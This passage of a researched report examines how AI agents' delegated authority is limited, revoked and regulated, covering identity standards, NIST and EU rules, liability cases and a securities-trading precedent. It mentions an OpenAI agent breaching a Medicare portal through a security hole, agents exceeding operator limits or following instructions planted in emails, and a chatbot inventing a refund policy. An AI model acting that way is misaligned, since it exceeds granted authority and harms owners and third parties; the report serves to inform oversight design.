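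Finally, if the owner revokes the packaging agent's authority on day 9, the server stops issuing tokens, but a supplier that checks only signatures will honour an existing token until it expires. In ten minutes, an agent that places a £200 order every 30 seconds could spend £4,000. If the sub-agent's £1,000 monthly limit is enforced, it can place at most five orders. The supplier could instead ask the server before every order whether the token is still valid. Revocation would then take effect immediately, but the shop couldn't order anything while the server was down.

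### What is settled and what is still a draft

Most of these standards come from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the body responsible for many of the internet's basic protocols. Anyone may submit a draft, which lapses after six months unless its writers renew it. A working group can adopt a draft and revise it, often for years, before the IETF publishes a final version. The IETF has published final versions of OAuth 2.0, Rich Authorization Requests, DPoP and the token exchange that our sub-agent used. SPIFFE comes from a separate open-source project, and mature software implements it.

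Agent developers already use some of these tools. The Model Context Protocol relies on OAuth as its main method of authorisation (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*). But the OpenID Foundation (2026), a standards body for online identity, told the US government that people expect fine-grained control from identity systems whose use and deployment are still maturing.

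The proposals written specifically for agents are much less settled. *Do We Need New Protocols, or Better Architecture?* (Flanagan, 2026) is a guide to them written after IETF 127, the IETF's November 2026 meeting. One proposal, the AI Identity Management System (AIMS), is a draft in the IETF working group on identifying programs across multiple systems. AIMS is mainly an architecture, meaning it describes how existing standards could work together for agents and adds few new mechanisms.

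Two other proposals, developed independently, are both called AAuth. Dick Hardt, who edited the OAuth 2.0 standard, proposes a separate protocol, which the OpenID Foundation is now using as an input to its own work. Jonathan Rosenberg and Pat White propose an extension of OAuth. A buyer whose vendor promises "AAuth support" should ask which one the vendor means.

The San Francisco meeting did not settle which approach will win. Flanagan describes a joint session on whether OAuth identifies a piece of software or a running copy of it, and an exploratory session on tracing what agents do with delegated authority. The IETF uses such exploratory sessions to find out whether a topic deserves a working group, so a shared format for following an order across several companies' logs is probably years away. Flanagan also suspects that deciding when to use these mechanisms and what information to send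 through them will be at least as hard as developing them.

In March 2026 the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, published a guide for deployers, *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026). In September Nvidia released a platform that controls an agent's identity, authority and access while it runs, according to Jadhav's *Nvidia adds identity and delegated authority controls for AI agents* (2026). A large firm can assemble a workable system from such products today, at least for agents that operate only within the firm.

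### NIST's work in 2026

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) writes guidance that many private firms follow voluntarily. In February 2026 it began an AI Agent Standards Initiative, which covers industry-led standards, open-source protocols, and research on security and identity, according to Paktiti's *Everything you should know about NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative*.

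In a concept paper that NIST published on 5 February, Booth and colleagues propose to apply existing identity standards to agents in a laboratory, using commercial products, and then to write a practice guide from the results. Much of the paper consists of questions, including how to revoke an agent's keys and how to tie its actions to a human's authorisation. NIST accepted comments until 2 April and received more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026).

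The project starts with agents inside a company, and Booth and colleagues leave agents from untrusted outside sources for possible later work. For our shop, NIST would help manage the agent's access to the stock records but wouldn't help the supplier decide whether to trust an unknown agent. Managing access is the easier problem because one organisation controls both the agent and the records.

A separate NIST project adapts the agency's catalogue of security controls to AI. Two of the project's five use cases concern agents, one for single agents and one for groups, according to the consultancy IDMWORKS.

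On 27 August, Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo, who helped write the concept paper, criticized current practice in NIST's *Back to the Future*. They wrote that early deployments were "prioritizing feature development and immediate value over security". People share their passwords with agents, leave long-lasting keys in unprotected files, and run agents on their own computers with all their own access rights. Fisher and Galluzzo stress that security specialists have fought these habits for decades. Many large firms were already expanding their use of agents by then.

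On 27 October, NIST published *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), the follow-up on design principles promised in the August post. The practice guide, which would show an ordinary firm how to build the system, is still to come.

In October, NIST also joined the National Security Agency and CISA in issuing guidance on misbehaving agents. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) contains ten voluntary practices, mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, so it suits cases like the Medicare breach, which happened during testing. The agencies recommend a strict list of the network addresses an agent may reach, a monitored gateway for its traffic, and a way to block or terminate it quickly. They tell developers to expect agents to find and exploit security holes frequently.

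The guidance defines a "control incident" as a significant action an agent takes that breaks the operator's limits without anyone having instructed it. An unauthorised payment can qualify. But if an attacker planted the instruction, the agencies count the action as instructed and do not treat it as the primary cause of a control incident. Suppose the shop's agent doubles its orders. This may be a control incident if the agent acted on its own, but it is an attack if the agent followed an instruction planted in a supplier's email. The owner sees the same extra stock either way and might need weeks to find out which happened, so any reporting system built on this definition should accept reports before anyone knows the cause.

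Parnes (2026) objects in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that the guidance leaves victims dangerously exposed. The agencies do recommend coordinating with affected parties and giving them a way to submit reports, but developers can ignore all ten practices, so Parnes is right that victims can't count on them.

NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a notice from 2 November, announces a report on a May workshop with more than 400 participants. The future work it lists includes updating NIST's general guidelines on incident response and clarifying the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users. After a bad order, the shop would face the same questions of how to respond and who is responsible.

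### Problems the tools do not yet solve

Security engineers try to give each program only the access its task requires, a principle known as least privilege. Booth and colleagues ask how a firm can do this when nobody can fully predict what an agent will need. For example, a supplier might move its price list to an unfamiliar website. An agent given access to the whole web in advance can read the list but can also visit any other site, while one limited to known sites has to stop and ask its owner.

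SpruceID, a company that makes identity software, told NIST that an agent should keep one lasting identity but receive temporary permissions for each task. This seems like the right design for the shop, but it doesn't settle who decides which permissions a task requires. A fixed rule will give the wrong permissions for unusual tasks, a second AI model can make its own mistakes, and a person will eventually lose patience with making these decisions.

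Repeated requests lead to approval fatigue, in which people approve without reading. NIST compares this to an attack on login systems in which criminals send repeated approval requests to a user's phone until the user gives in. A badly designed agent can have the same effect by accident. An owner who has approved 39 harmless requests today probably won't study the 40th. The log will still show that a human approved the action, so it will overstate how much oversight took place.

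One remedy is for the owner to approve a plan instead of individual steps. On Monday the agent could propose nine orders from four suppliers for at most £1,900, and the server could turn the approved plan into nine narrow tokens. The agent would ask again only if it needed to depart from the plan. Fisher and Galluzzo mention such "flight plans" among the solutions AI companies are developing. The owner has fewer requests to read, but a mistake in the plan can affect all nine orders.

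These tools are harder to apply to consumers than to firms, because no security team decides how consumers connect their agents. Someone who gives an agent the password to a shopping account has bypassed nearly every tool in this section. The agent can do whatever the account allows, the shop may be unable to tell the agent from the customer, and the customer can revoke access only by changing the password. The FIDO Alliance, which develops alternatives to passwords, is looking at credentials that would tie an agent to its user, but NIST describes this as early work. Fisher and Galluzzo think people will keep sharing passwords with agents until the secure method is also the easy one. They are probably right, since decades of warnings have not stopped people from sharing passwords with each other.

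Better identification also reduces privacy. In Flanagan's example, a traveller asks an agent for a cheap flight that suits her medical condition and gets her to a job interview without her employer finding out. An airline needs only part of this information, but if several services can link the agent's requests to one person, they could piece together the rest. A service can often check that an agent has authority to act without learning whose authority it is, and a good standard would make this the default.

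Chains of agents cause problems even inside firms. NHIMG's *NIST AI agent identity standards are redefining enterprise governance* explains that OAuth works when one agent acts for one person, but does not fully handle cases where agent A delegates to B and B calls on C. The 2020 token exchange standard lets a token list earlier agents in the chain. But under the standard, the receiving service must base its decision only on the token's main contents and the current agent, and treat the earlier agents as background information. Suppose a supplier has banned the shop's ordering agent after a run of false orders. If the packaging agent arrives with a valid token, a supplier that follows the standard would accept it, even though the token shows that the banned agent sent it.

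Revocation gets harder when the chain crosses company boundaries. The shop can instruct its own authorisation server, but it can't control a supplier's server. *Upgrade or Switch*, a paper from the MIT Media Lab, argues that agents need instant revocation, which the web's present systems of names and certificates can't deliver. The paper considers both improving those systems and replacing them. The OpenID Foundation has published a standard that lets one company immediately warn another about a compromised account, but both companies have to implement it and agree to act on the warnings.

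Even instant revocation would not take back data an agent has already received. A representative of the software company Atsign makes this point in a comment under the August post, noting that most designs only stop the agent's next request. If the packaging agent has downloaded the shop's customer list, cancelling its token does not delete the copy.

### Can permissions govern what an agent does?

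Fisher and Galluzzo argue that existing identity standards are the right foundation. They say that firms can already issue short-lived, tightly scoped tokens, and that most of the danger comes from firms that don't. AIMS follows the same approach.

One criticism of these tools is that they lack features agents need. Hardt, in *Software Is Changing*, notes that agents choose their tools as they go and often need a decision in the middle of a task, but today's protocols treat a pending decision as an error. If the shop's owner is on a plane when her agent proposes an £800 order, the server should respond "wait", perhaps for six hours. Hardt adds that SPIFFE identities work only within the organisation or group of systems that trusts them. Engineers could fill both gaps with extensions to OAuth or with a new protocol, but nobody yet has enough experience with the alternatives to know which will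 work better.

The other complaint would apply to any protocol. Hardt observes that permission to read email looks the same whether an agent is summarising the messages or copying them all. Reyzelman (2026), in *Intent, Not Identity*, similarly argues that a website can learn from an identity which agent is asking, but not whether to let it in. One reader of the August post goes further, writing that permissions "control the reach but not what the agent does with the permission".

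Limiting an agent's reach matters a great deal. If an agent's tokens never allow it to spend more than £280 in total, the shop using it can lose only £280 through them, however strange the agent's reasoning. The existing standards are good enough for limits on money, suppliers and time, and a firm that waits for something better is taking an unnecessary risk. These standards can't detect an agent that buys umbrellas through a dry June, and neither AAuth proposal could do so reliably. The fault lies in the agent's judgement, so the shop needs somebody to look at what it is buying.

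Permissions also work only on systems that enforce them. OpenAI's agent had no permission to enter the Medicare portal but got in through a security hole. Blocking the agent's access to the live internet would have helped where a stricter token would not, which is why the October guidance emphasizes network controls so heavily.

### How long the tools have taken

Researchers described most of these needs before agents were common. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* (Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, OpenAI, December 2023) proposed restricting what an agent can do, requiring approval for important actions, making agents traceable to a responsible person, and keeping the ability to shut them down. It also discussed how hard it is to review many decisions quickly, and left much of the technical work as open questions.

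South and colleagues introduced the chain of authority from person to agent in their January 2025 paper on authenticated delegation. They proposed adding two tokens to the existing OAuth and login standards, one that identifies the agent and one that records what the user has delegated to it. They also suggested translating a user's plain-language instructions into permissions that a machine can enforce and a person can inspect. The OpenID Foundation followed with a white paper in October 2025.

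In a concept paper published 26 months after OpenAI's, NIST was still asking how to handle delegation and revocation. Between the two papers, developers released or substantially upgraded most of the 30 products in the AI Agent Index. The warnings came early enough, but turning them into tools took longer than building the agents.

Rich Authorization Requests took about four years to go from first draft to published standard. If AIMS took as long, it would be finished around 2030. It may go faster because it reuses existing parts. Firms can also adopt a draft before it is final, but they risk having to rebuild later.

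In the table below, "required" also covers the rules of individual services, and dates for the older standards are approximate in the "proposed" column.

| Tool | Proposed | Published | Usable | Required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OAuth 2.0 (tokens instead of passwords) | 2010 | 2012 | Since 2012 | By services that allow outside programs in no other way |
| OAuth token revocation | By 2011 | 2013 | Yes, within one authorisation server's reach | No general requirement |
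| OAuth token exchange (narrower token for a sub-agent) | By 2014 | 2020 | Yes, but weak for long chains | No general requirement |
| SPIFFE (identity for each running program) | 2016 | By 2018 | Yes, for firms with technical staff | By some firms' own policies |
| Rich Authorization Requests (exact amounts and actions) | 2019 | 2023 | Where both sides support it | No general requirement |
| DPoP (protection against stolen tokens) | 2019 | 2023 | Where both sides support it | No general requirement |
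| Transaction Tokens (context within one organisation) | 2023 | Draft | Early versions only | No |
| South and colleagues' agent and delegation tokens | January 2025 | As research, not as a standard | No common product | No |
| Agent Payments Protocol (signed mandates) | September 2025 | First version September 2025 | Sample code since September 2025; a purchase needs a seller and payment firm that support it | No general requirement |
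| AIMS (architecture for agent identity) | 2026 | Draft | Its existing components only | No |
| AAuth (Hardt) | By 2026 | Draft | Not as a settled standard | No |
| AAuth (Rosenberg and White) | By 2026 | Draft | Not as a settled standard | No |
| NIST practice guide on agent identity | February 2026 | Not yet | No | No; voluntary when it appears |
| Incident practices from NIST, NSA and CISA | October 2026 | October 2026 | Yes, mainly for AI developers | No; voluntary |

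## What have lawmakers and regulators put in place for AI agents?

No general law requires a shop or its software vendor to give an AI agent narrow tokens or signed mandates, or to provide a way to cancel the agent's authority. But governments have published a good deal about agents, most of it in 2026. These documents range from voluntary advice to a statute with large fines. Those that deal most directly with limits on an agent's authority tend to have the least legal force.

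### Guidance that asks for limits

On 22 January 2026, Singapore launched the Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, developed by the Infocomm Media Development Authority, a state agency. The responsible ministry, in MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), calls it the world's first comprehensive guide for businesses that deploy agents. Firms should start by assessing the risks and limiting the agent's powers, according to Human Resources Online's *New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI to guide Singapore organisations*. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore governance framework for agentic AI launched* (2026) lists the next steps: making humans meaningfully accountable, adding technical controls, and enabling end users to act responsibly.

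This order makes sense because the owner has much less to monitor if our shop's agent can reach only 12 suppliers and an account holding £500 than if it can reach the whole web and the main bank account.

According to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*, compliance with the framework is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, including agents they buy from others. A firm that sets no limits on its agents therefore does not break any rule. If an agent causes a loss, the victim could cite the framework as evidence of what a careful firm would have done, though a court might not accept the argument.

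The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises how UK financial firms treat their customers, has mostly applied existing rules to AI agents and does not plan to introduce extra regulations for AI. It relies on the Consumer Duty, which requires firms to avoid causing foreseeable harm and to support their customers, and on a regime that makes named senior managers answer for their parts of the business.

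The Mills Review of AI in retail finance, led by senior FCA official Sheldon Mills, appeared in July 2026. It has no legal force of its own. In October, the FCA was incorporating six recommendations from the review into existing work and planning to test how firms use AI, according to EconoTimes' *UK Regulator Urges AI Providers to Clarify Financial Advice Limits* (2026).

Personal agents such as Meta's Muse were already on the market by 30 October 2026, when four UK regulators published *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (DRCF, 2026), a joint statement on how existing law applies to such agents. The four are the FCA and the competition, data protection and communications regulators, which work together through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF). On 16 November the DRCF sent a joint letter to ministers (DRCF, 2026). The regulators wrote that firms' engagement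 with them "has not been consistently early or open" (quoted in Loosemore, 2026, *Latest Agentic Score*). Loosemore complains that no senior figure in government has said how public services will respond to agents acting for citizens.

The FCA published its expectations for AI agents on 24 November. Its *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026) addresses technology providers and social media platforms as well as financial firms. Albu (2026) writes in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* that a regulated firm should be able to show that it understands how much autonomy its systems have and what controls they need, even if it bought those systems from someone else.

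The FCA also wants firms to prepare for customers who use their own agents to deal with them. A firm needs to establish that it is dealing with an agent, what consents are in place and what the agent may do. It should then consider whether to accept payments that an agent instructs, and what liability it would take on if it did.

These are the right questions to ask about delegated authority, but the FCA leaves firms to answer most of them. One bank could accept a £300 payment from an agent and another could refuse the same payment, and both could say they had considered the questions. Examples of good and poor practice may make firms' answers more consistent over time, and FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026) collects some from the regulator's supervision and testing work. O'Hanlon (2026) reports in *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI* that the FCA wants clear limits on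 agents to protect consumers.

The FCA has more power over companies that need its permission to operate. *UK finance watchdog warns AI agent builders they may need a licence* (Stan, 2026) reports that describing a business as a technology provider does not remove the need for authorisation. A business tends to need it when its agent goes from giving information to moving money, arranging loans or making investment decisions. Some products will need authorisation at launch, and others will need it only after they change. For example, an agent might compare savings accounts in January and gain the ability to move money between them in a June update. This authority creep could turn a lawful product into an unlicensed one. The FCA says it will use its powers against such services if necessary, and those powers come from statutes that predate AI agents.

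### Guidance that leaves agents out

On 17 April 2026, three US banking regulators replaced the guidance that banks had used since 2011 to manage the risks of their statistical models. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2, excludes generative and agentic AI models in its third footnote because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". The footnote adds that a bank's own risk management should determine the controls for any tool the guidance does not cover.

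The exclusion changes less than it might seem to, because SR 26-2 sets no enforceable standards. Supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, but they can still act if poor management of model risk leads to unsafe practices or violations of law.

Banks lack a shared reference for agents. SR 26-2 suggests that a bank extending a model, such as a credit-scoring formula, beyond its original use should consider further analysis and review its existing controls. The regulators do not recommend this for agents, although the advice would have suited them well. The hypothetical bank whose refund agent began by making recommendations and was paying up to £1,000 by September needed a review each time the agent's authority increased.

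Two American Banker articles draw different lessons. *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* argues that bankers must now sort out agentic AI for themselves. *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* argues that agents still need governance, and that regulators left them out because the technology moves too fast for a fixed framework. The footnote supports the second article as a matter of law, but a bank still has to guess what its examiner will consider adequate.

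The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency said in its bulletin on the guidance, *Model Risk Management* (2026), that the agencies planned to issue a request for information "in the near future" on topics including banks' use of agentic AI. The agencies would still have to read the replies before writing any further guidance.

State officials have been less willing to wait. Pape (2026), in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*, reports that state agencies supervise about 79 per cent of US banks and that in September their umbrella group published questions, documents and risk tiers that examiners may use for AI. Pape (2026), in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*, reports that a group of attorneys general wants Congress to move in the opposite direction from the federal agencies, which excluded agents. Harker (2026), in *Bank examiners already have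 a good template for regulating AI*, argues that examiners can use some of their existing tools to check that these systems operate safely.

Three top US regulators, including the Federal Reserve, have been questioning banks about advanced AI, including whether they can control increasingly autonomous systems, according to *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026). This may well make banks more careful, but it doesn't help their customers or suppliers, because the questions are private.

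### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act is the broadest binding law on AI. It has no separate category for agents, but they clearly fit its definition of an AI system, which covers software that operates with some autonomy and produces outputs, such as decisions, that can influence its surroundings. The duties that apply depend on the model inside the agent and on what people use the agent for.

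The duties have taken effect in stages. Bans on a short list of practices, such as some forms of manipulation, have applied since 2 February 2025. Duties on developers of general-purpose models, which power most agents, have applied since 2 August 2025. These developers must document their models, and developers of the most capable ones must also assess and reduce serious risks. A year later, the European Commission gained the power to fine them. Since August 2026, providers have also had to design AI systems that deal directly with people to make clear that they are AI, unless this is obvious. This rule could apply when the shop's agent emails an order to a sales clerk in Lyon, but there is no person to inform when the agent places the same order through the supplier's software.

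The EU AI Act's rules for high-risk uses come closest to bounded delegation, but the EU has postponed them. These uses include hiring, credit scoring and the operation of critical infrastructure. Providers must build systems that keep logs and that people can understand, override and stop. Deployers must assign competent people to oversee them. The rules were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but amendments known as the digital omnibus moved the date to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices.

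If a bank had put an agent to work on loan applications in December 2025, the agent would have been in production for two years before the EU duty to make it stoppable took effect. Another postponement would make this governance lag longer.

These rules will not apply to most agents, because ordering stock, writing code and paying invoices are not on the high-risk list. Even for listed uses, the Act requires oversight of the system as a whole but does not require authority to narrow when one agent passes it to another.

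The Act partly addresses authority creep. If a firm changes a system's purpose so that the system becomes high-risk, the firm takes on the duties of a provider. An employer that lets its meeting-scheduling agent start ranking job applicants could take on these duties without realising it. But raising a refund agent's limit from £50 to £1,000 would not trigger the provision, because the agent's purpose stays the same.

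### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, AI companies signed a set of voluntary commitments with President Trump, called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI, as Arnold & Porter (November 2026) explains in *What's In A Name? Executive Order Directs Agencies To Say 'Super Intelligence'...*. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have since agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to Reuters (December 2026), in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls, which the auditors might audit against, are due a month later, by 31 January 2027.

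These deadlines apply to developers. They don't require a shop, a bank or a software vendor to limit what an agent may do for its customers. The standards could matter for agents that the six companies run themselves. For example, good internal controls might have prevented the Medicare breach. But even if a developer passes its audit, a vendor can still sell the shop an agent with no working spending limit.

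| Instrument | Date | Legal force | Limits on an agent's authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore's agentic AI framework | 22 January 2026 | Voluntary | Set limits on the agent's powers at the start |
| US model-risk guidance, SR 26-2 | 17 April 2026 | Unenforceable, and excludes agents | Each bank chooses its own |
| FCA expectations | 24 November 2026 | Guidance on binding older rules | Know the system's autonomy; establish what a customer's agent may do |
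| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Since 2 August 2025 | Binding on developers | None for individual grants of authority |
| EU AI Act, high-risk uses | From 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | Binding once in application | People must be able to override and stop the system |
| White House accord | 29 September 2026; deadlines to 31 January 2027 | Voluntary | No commitment reported on customers' agents |

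### Does anyone have to report an incident?

Some binding duties to report AI incidents exist, but they are narrow and none is specific to agents.

Under the EU AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. The Act defines a serious incident by its results, such as a death, serious damage to property, or serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. Providers of high-risk systems will have a similar duty once the postponed rules apply. In California, a law in force since January 2026 gives large AI developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Such incidents include losing control of a model, where this results in injury. An agent overspending by £4,000 would fall far below both thresholds.

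A US rule requires banks to tell regulators of a serious breach within 36 hours (Pape, 2026, *Regulators answered half of banks' data-security asks*). The rule applies whether an agent or a human intruder causes the breach, which is an advantage of technology-neutral drafting. But an agent that misreads an invoice and pays the wrong amount has not breached security in the usual sense, so the bank might not have to report the error.

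The Trump administration has demanded much broader disclosure. After Anthropic revealed a breach, the administration's AI task force declared on 9 October that companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models". Eastland (2026) notes in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that the task force did not specify the consequences. Companies that depend on the government's goodwill may comply. But a press statement doesn't define an incident or set a penalty, so it is a weak substitute for a statute.

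Australia plans legislation for 2027 in response to the Medicare breach. Existing European and Californian laws would probably not have required OpenAI to warn Australia about the breach, because nobody was hurt and the direct damage was small. The incidents other deployers could learn the most from often do similarly little harm. If a thousand shops each lose £300 to the same flaw, no single loss is serious, and no law discussed here requires the vendor to tell anyone.

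### Who pays when an agent exceeds its authority?

The loss might fall on the user who gave the instructions, the deployer that put the agent into service, or the developer that built the agent or its model. Our shop is both user and deployer. A bank that offers an agent to its customers is the deployer, and the customers are the users.

In the law of human agency, actual authority is what the principal has granted the agent, and apparent authority is what an outsider reasonably believes the agent has because of the principal's own conduct. If a stock clerk with a £500 limit orders £800 of cups, and the supplier doesn't know about the limit, the shop normally has to pay, though it can then discipline the clerk. If the supplier did know, the shop can usually refuse to pay, and the supplier normally has no claim against the clerk either.

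Software can't be an agent in this legal sense. According to PYMNTS, a payments news outlet, courts will probably ask instead whether the company or person that deployed the software authorised its conduct. A shop that gives an AI agent its login and payment card will therefore struggle to deny responsibility for an order that looks normal to outsiders.

An agent's limits may therefore protect the shop better if suppliers can see them. If the shop's token shows a limit of £280 and the supplier ships £4,800 of goods anyway, the supplier can hardly claim it believed the order was authorised. The shop cannot make this argument if it told only the agent about the limit.

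Few cases have been decided, and they fit AI agents only loosely. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), an airline's chatbot invented a refund policy for bereaved passengers, and the airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this argument and ordered Air Canada to pay about C$812, including interest and fees. Darrow's *The Agentic Liability Shift* treats the case as part of a global standard, "If your AI agent breaks it, you bought it." The case is weak support for such a standard because it is a small-claims ruling that does not bind other courts. It also concerned a chatbot that gave false information rather than one that spent someone's money.

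*Quoine v B2C2* (2020), decided by Singapore's Court of Appeal, is closer to a case of an AI agent making a mistaken purchase. After a fault on a cryptocurrency exchange, trading programs swapped ether for bitcoin at about 250 times the market rate. The exchange cancelled the trades, but the court held that it had no right to do so because the contracts were valid. To decide whether the winning side had knowingly exploited a mistake, the majority looked at what its programmer knew and intended when he wrote the program. This test works for software that follows fixed rules but is harder to apply to an AI agent, because its developer may not know what it will buy.

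Vendors may face direct claims too. PYMNTS describes a US case in which job applicants sued Workday, a maker of HR software, alleging that its screening tool discriminated. The court let the claims proceed on the theory that Workday had acted as an agent of the employers using the tool. The ruling was preliminary and did not establish that Workday was liable.

California's AB 316 stops defendants from arguing that they are not responsible because the AI acted autonomously. But Srinivasan (2026) points out that when three companies' systems interact, AB 316 does not settle which company is responsible. She sees a similar problem under the EU AI Act. An agent may call another provider's tool in the middle of a task, and the deployer may not know which other agents have worked on its behalf.

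*When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* (Rossini, 2026), published in the law journal Just Security, finds fundamental gaps in liability for agents, especially for the developers of AI models. One reason is that the developer and the deployer both shape what an agent does, so each can blame the other. Technology contracts also typically put the risk on customers rather than suppliers, according to *Legal framework for AI agent liability remains undefined*.

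From 9 December 2026, a new EU law will require member states to apply strict liability to defective software, including AI, so victims will not have to prove that the producer was careless. Only individuals can claim, and only for harms such as injury, damage to private property or loss of personal data. A business that loses money on a mistaken order cannot claim. The European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025.

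A bipartisan group of US senators wants to hold makers and users of advanced models civilly and criminally liable if the models are misused, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. For now, whoever deployed the agent will usually pay first and may then struggle to recover the money from anyone else.

### Are the existing rules enough?

Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, and David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar, think existing liability law would be more effective than new rules. The FCA took a similar view when it decided not to write extra regulations.

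Timing is probably the best argument for relying on general duties, because they apply from an agent's first day in production. The Consumer Duty took effect in July 2023, before most of today's agents existed, so for a UK bank's customers the governance lag is zero. A rule written for agents would always come after the agents it covers, and it might also become outdated. For example, a regulator that required one of the two AAuth proposals in 2026 could have chosen the one that fails.

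Existing law can also adapt to AI agents. Herbosch's *Liability for AI Agents* examines when developers and deployers should be liable for harm under tort law, the law of civil wrongs. According to a summary in The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence*, he argues that tort law needs targeted refinements rather than an overhaul, because AI raises distinctive problems only with complex systems and systems that benefit third parties. Courts have long decided what reasonable care means for new machines without a special statute for each one.

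Critics answer that knowing a firm is responsible isn't enough. Frankfurt Kurnit's *Agentic AI Part II* says negligence may eventually become a dominant basis for product-liability claims over agents, and that courts may ask whether a company took reasonable care in selecting its AI vendor. But nobody has defined reasonable care for agents, and Eastland's legal experts find few precedents on how careful companies must be. Vendors therefore can't be sure they have done enough, and careless ones can hope to escape liability. The European think tank interface adds that an agent's unpredictability makes it difficult to show that anyone could have prevented the harm. Weil (2026), in *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*, thinks liability is a promising tool but won't work until the law changes.

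Insurance doesn't yet fill the gap. American Banker cites a finding that US lawsuits related to generative AI grew by 978 per cent between 2021 and 2025, while standard policies left significant gaps in coverage. The number of lawsuits grew from a tiny base, since few people used generative AI in 2021. The coverage gaps still matter to any firm that assumes its insurer will pay for an agent's mistakes.

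A mistaken payment shows where each side is right. Suppose the shop's owner wants ten boxes of paper cups for £280, but the agent picks the wrong listing and orders ten pallets for £4,800. The owner had set a £500 limit in the vendor's app, but the vendor had added it only to the agent's instructions, not to the payment system. The supplier's software accepts the order, the bank pays, and the supplier refuses to take the cups back. The shop sells what it can and loses £3,000.

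Under English law, the supplier can probably keep the money unless it knew about the mistake. The bank will point out that the payment came with the shop's own credentials, though payment law has its own rules on consent. The model's developer has no contract with the shop, and English courts rarely award damages for purely financial loss in that situation. That leaves the vendor, whose terms limit its liability to a year's fees, or £360 at £30 a month. A court can strike out such a cap if it is unreasonable.

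As defenders of technology-neutral rules would expect, existing law readily establishes that the shop bears the loss first and that the vendor is the party to sue. The vendor's liability then depends on whether a reasonably careful company would enforce a spending limit outside the model. It should, for the reasons security engineers give, but no English statute or regulator has set that standard. The vendor can reply that other vendors also don't enforce limits outside the model and that its app worked as described.

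Courts are unlikely to settle the point soon, because the disputes that agents cause most often may be small ones, which are unlikely to set a precedent. A £3,000 dispute in England goes to the small claims track, where the winner usually can't recover lawyers' fees, so most owners would give up or accept the £360. If an owner did go ahead, the decision wouldn't bind other courts.

The result is different if a consumer suffers the same mistake while using an agent supplied by her UK bank. She can complain to the bank and then, free of charge, to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which decides what is fair and reasonable. The bank owes her the Consumer Duty, and a named senior manager answers to the FCA for the system. She doesn't have to prove what a careful software company would have done. The bank still has to guess what controls it needs, but it can afford advice, and the customer doesn't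 bear the loss if it guesses wrong.

Technology-neutral rules work reasonably well where a supervised firm is answerable for the agent and the victim has a cheap way to complain, but badly for a small business that buys an agent from an unsupervised vendor. Many of the office and purchasing agents now in production come from such vendors. The critics are right about those cases, but the remedy could be modest. A rule could require that any spending limit offered to a customer be enforced outside the model, which would decide the shop's claim against its vendor. The rule would not need to name a protocol, so the worry about rules going out of date would hardly apply.

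## Did rules follow failure in automated securities trading?

Stock markets had to deal with delegation to software long before AI agents existed. By 2009, high-speed trading programs accounted for more than half of US share trading, and some of them traded in the name of a broker that never checked their orders. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, then required brokers to enforce limits on every order before it reached an exchange. About a year after most of that rule took effect, one of the brokers subject to it lost more than $460 million because of faulty software.

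### Trading under a broker's name

Only registered brokers can be members of a US stock exchange, so everyone else has to trade through one. A broker attaches its own identifier to each order and is legally responsible for all trading under that identifier. Customers used to phone in their orders, and a person at the broker placed them. As trading sped up, brokers began letting customers' programs use the identifier directly.

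The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010), the proposal for the rule, describes two kinds of access. Under "direct market access", the customer's orders pass through the broker's computers on their way to the exchange, while under "sponsored access" they bypass those computers. Some brokers applied no checks to sponsored orders, an arrangement known as "naked" access.

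In all of these arrangements, the broker delegates authority by letting someone else's software use its right to trade, and it remains responsible for the result. With naked access, the broker delegates this authority without enforced limits.

Brokers had commercial reasons to allow naked access. Skipping the checks made trading faster and let customers keep their strategies private. Exchanges also gave volume discounts, so a broker could gain by gathering many customers' orders under one identifier. A research firm estimated in 2009 that naked access accounted for 38 per cent of daily US share trading, while one brokerage put the figure between 10 and 38 per cent. The SEC worried that competition would push cautious brokers into offering it too.

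A trading program could place more than 1,000 orders a second. The SEC calculated that a faulty program sending orders for 300 shares at $20 a share would place 120,000 orders worth $720 million if nobody noticed for two minutes.

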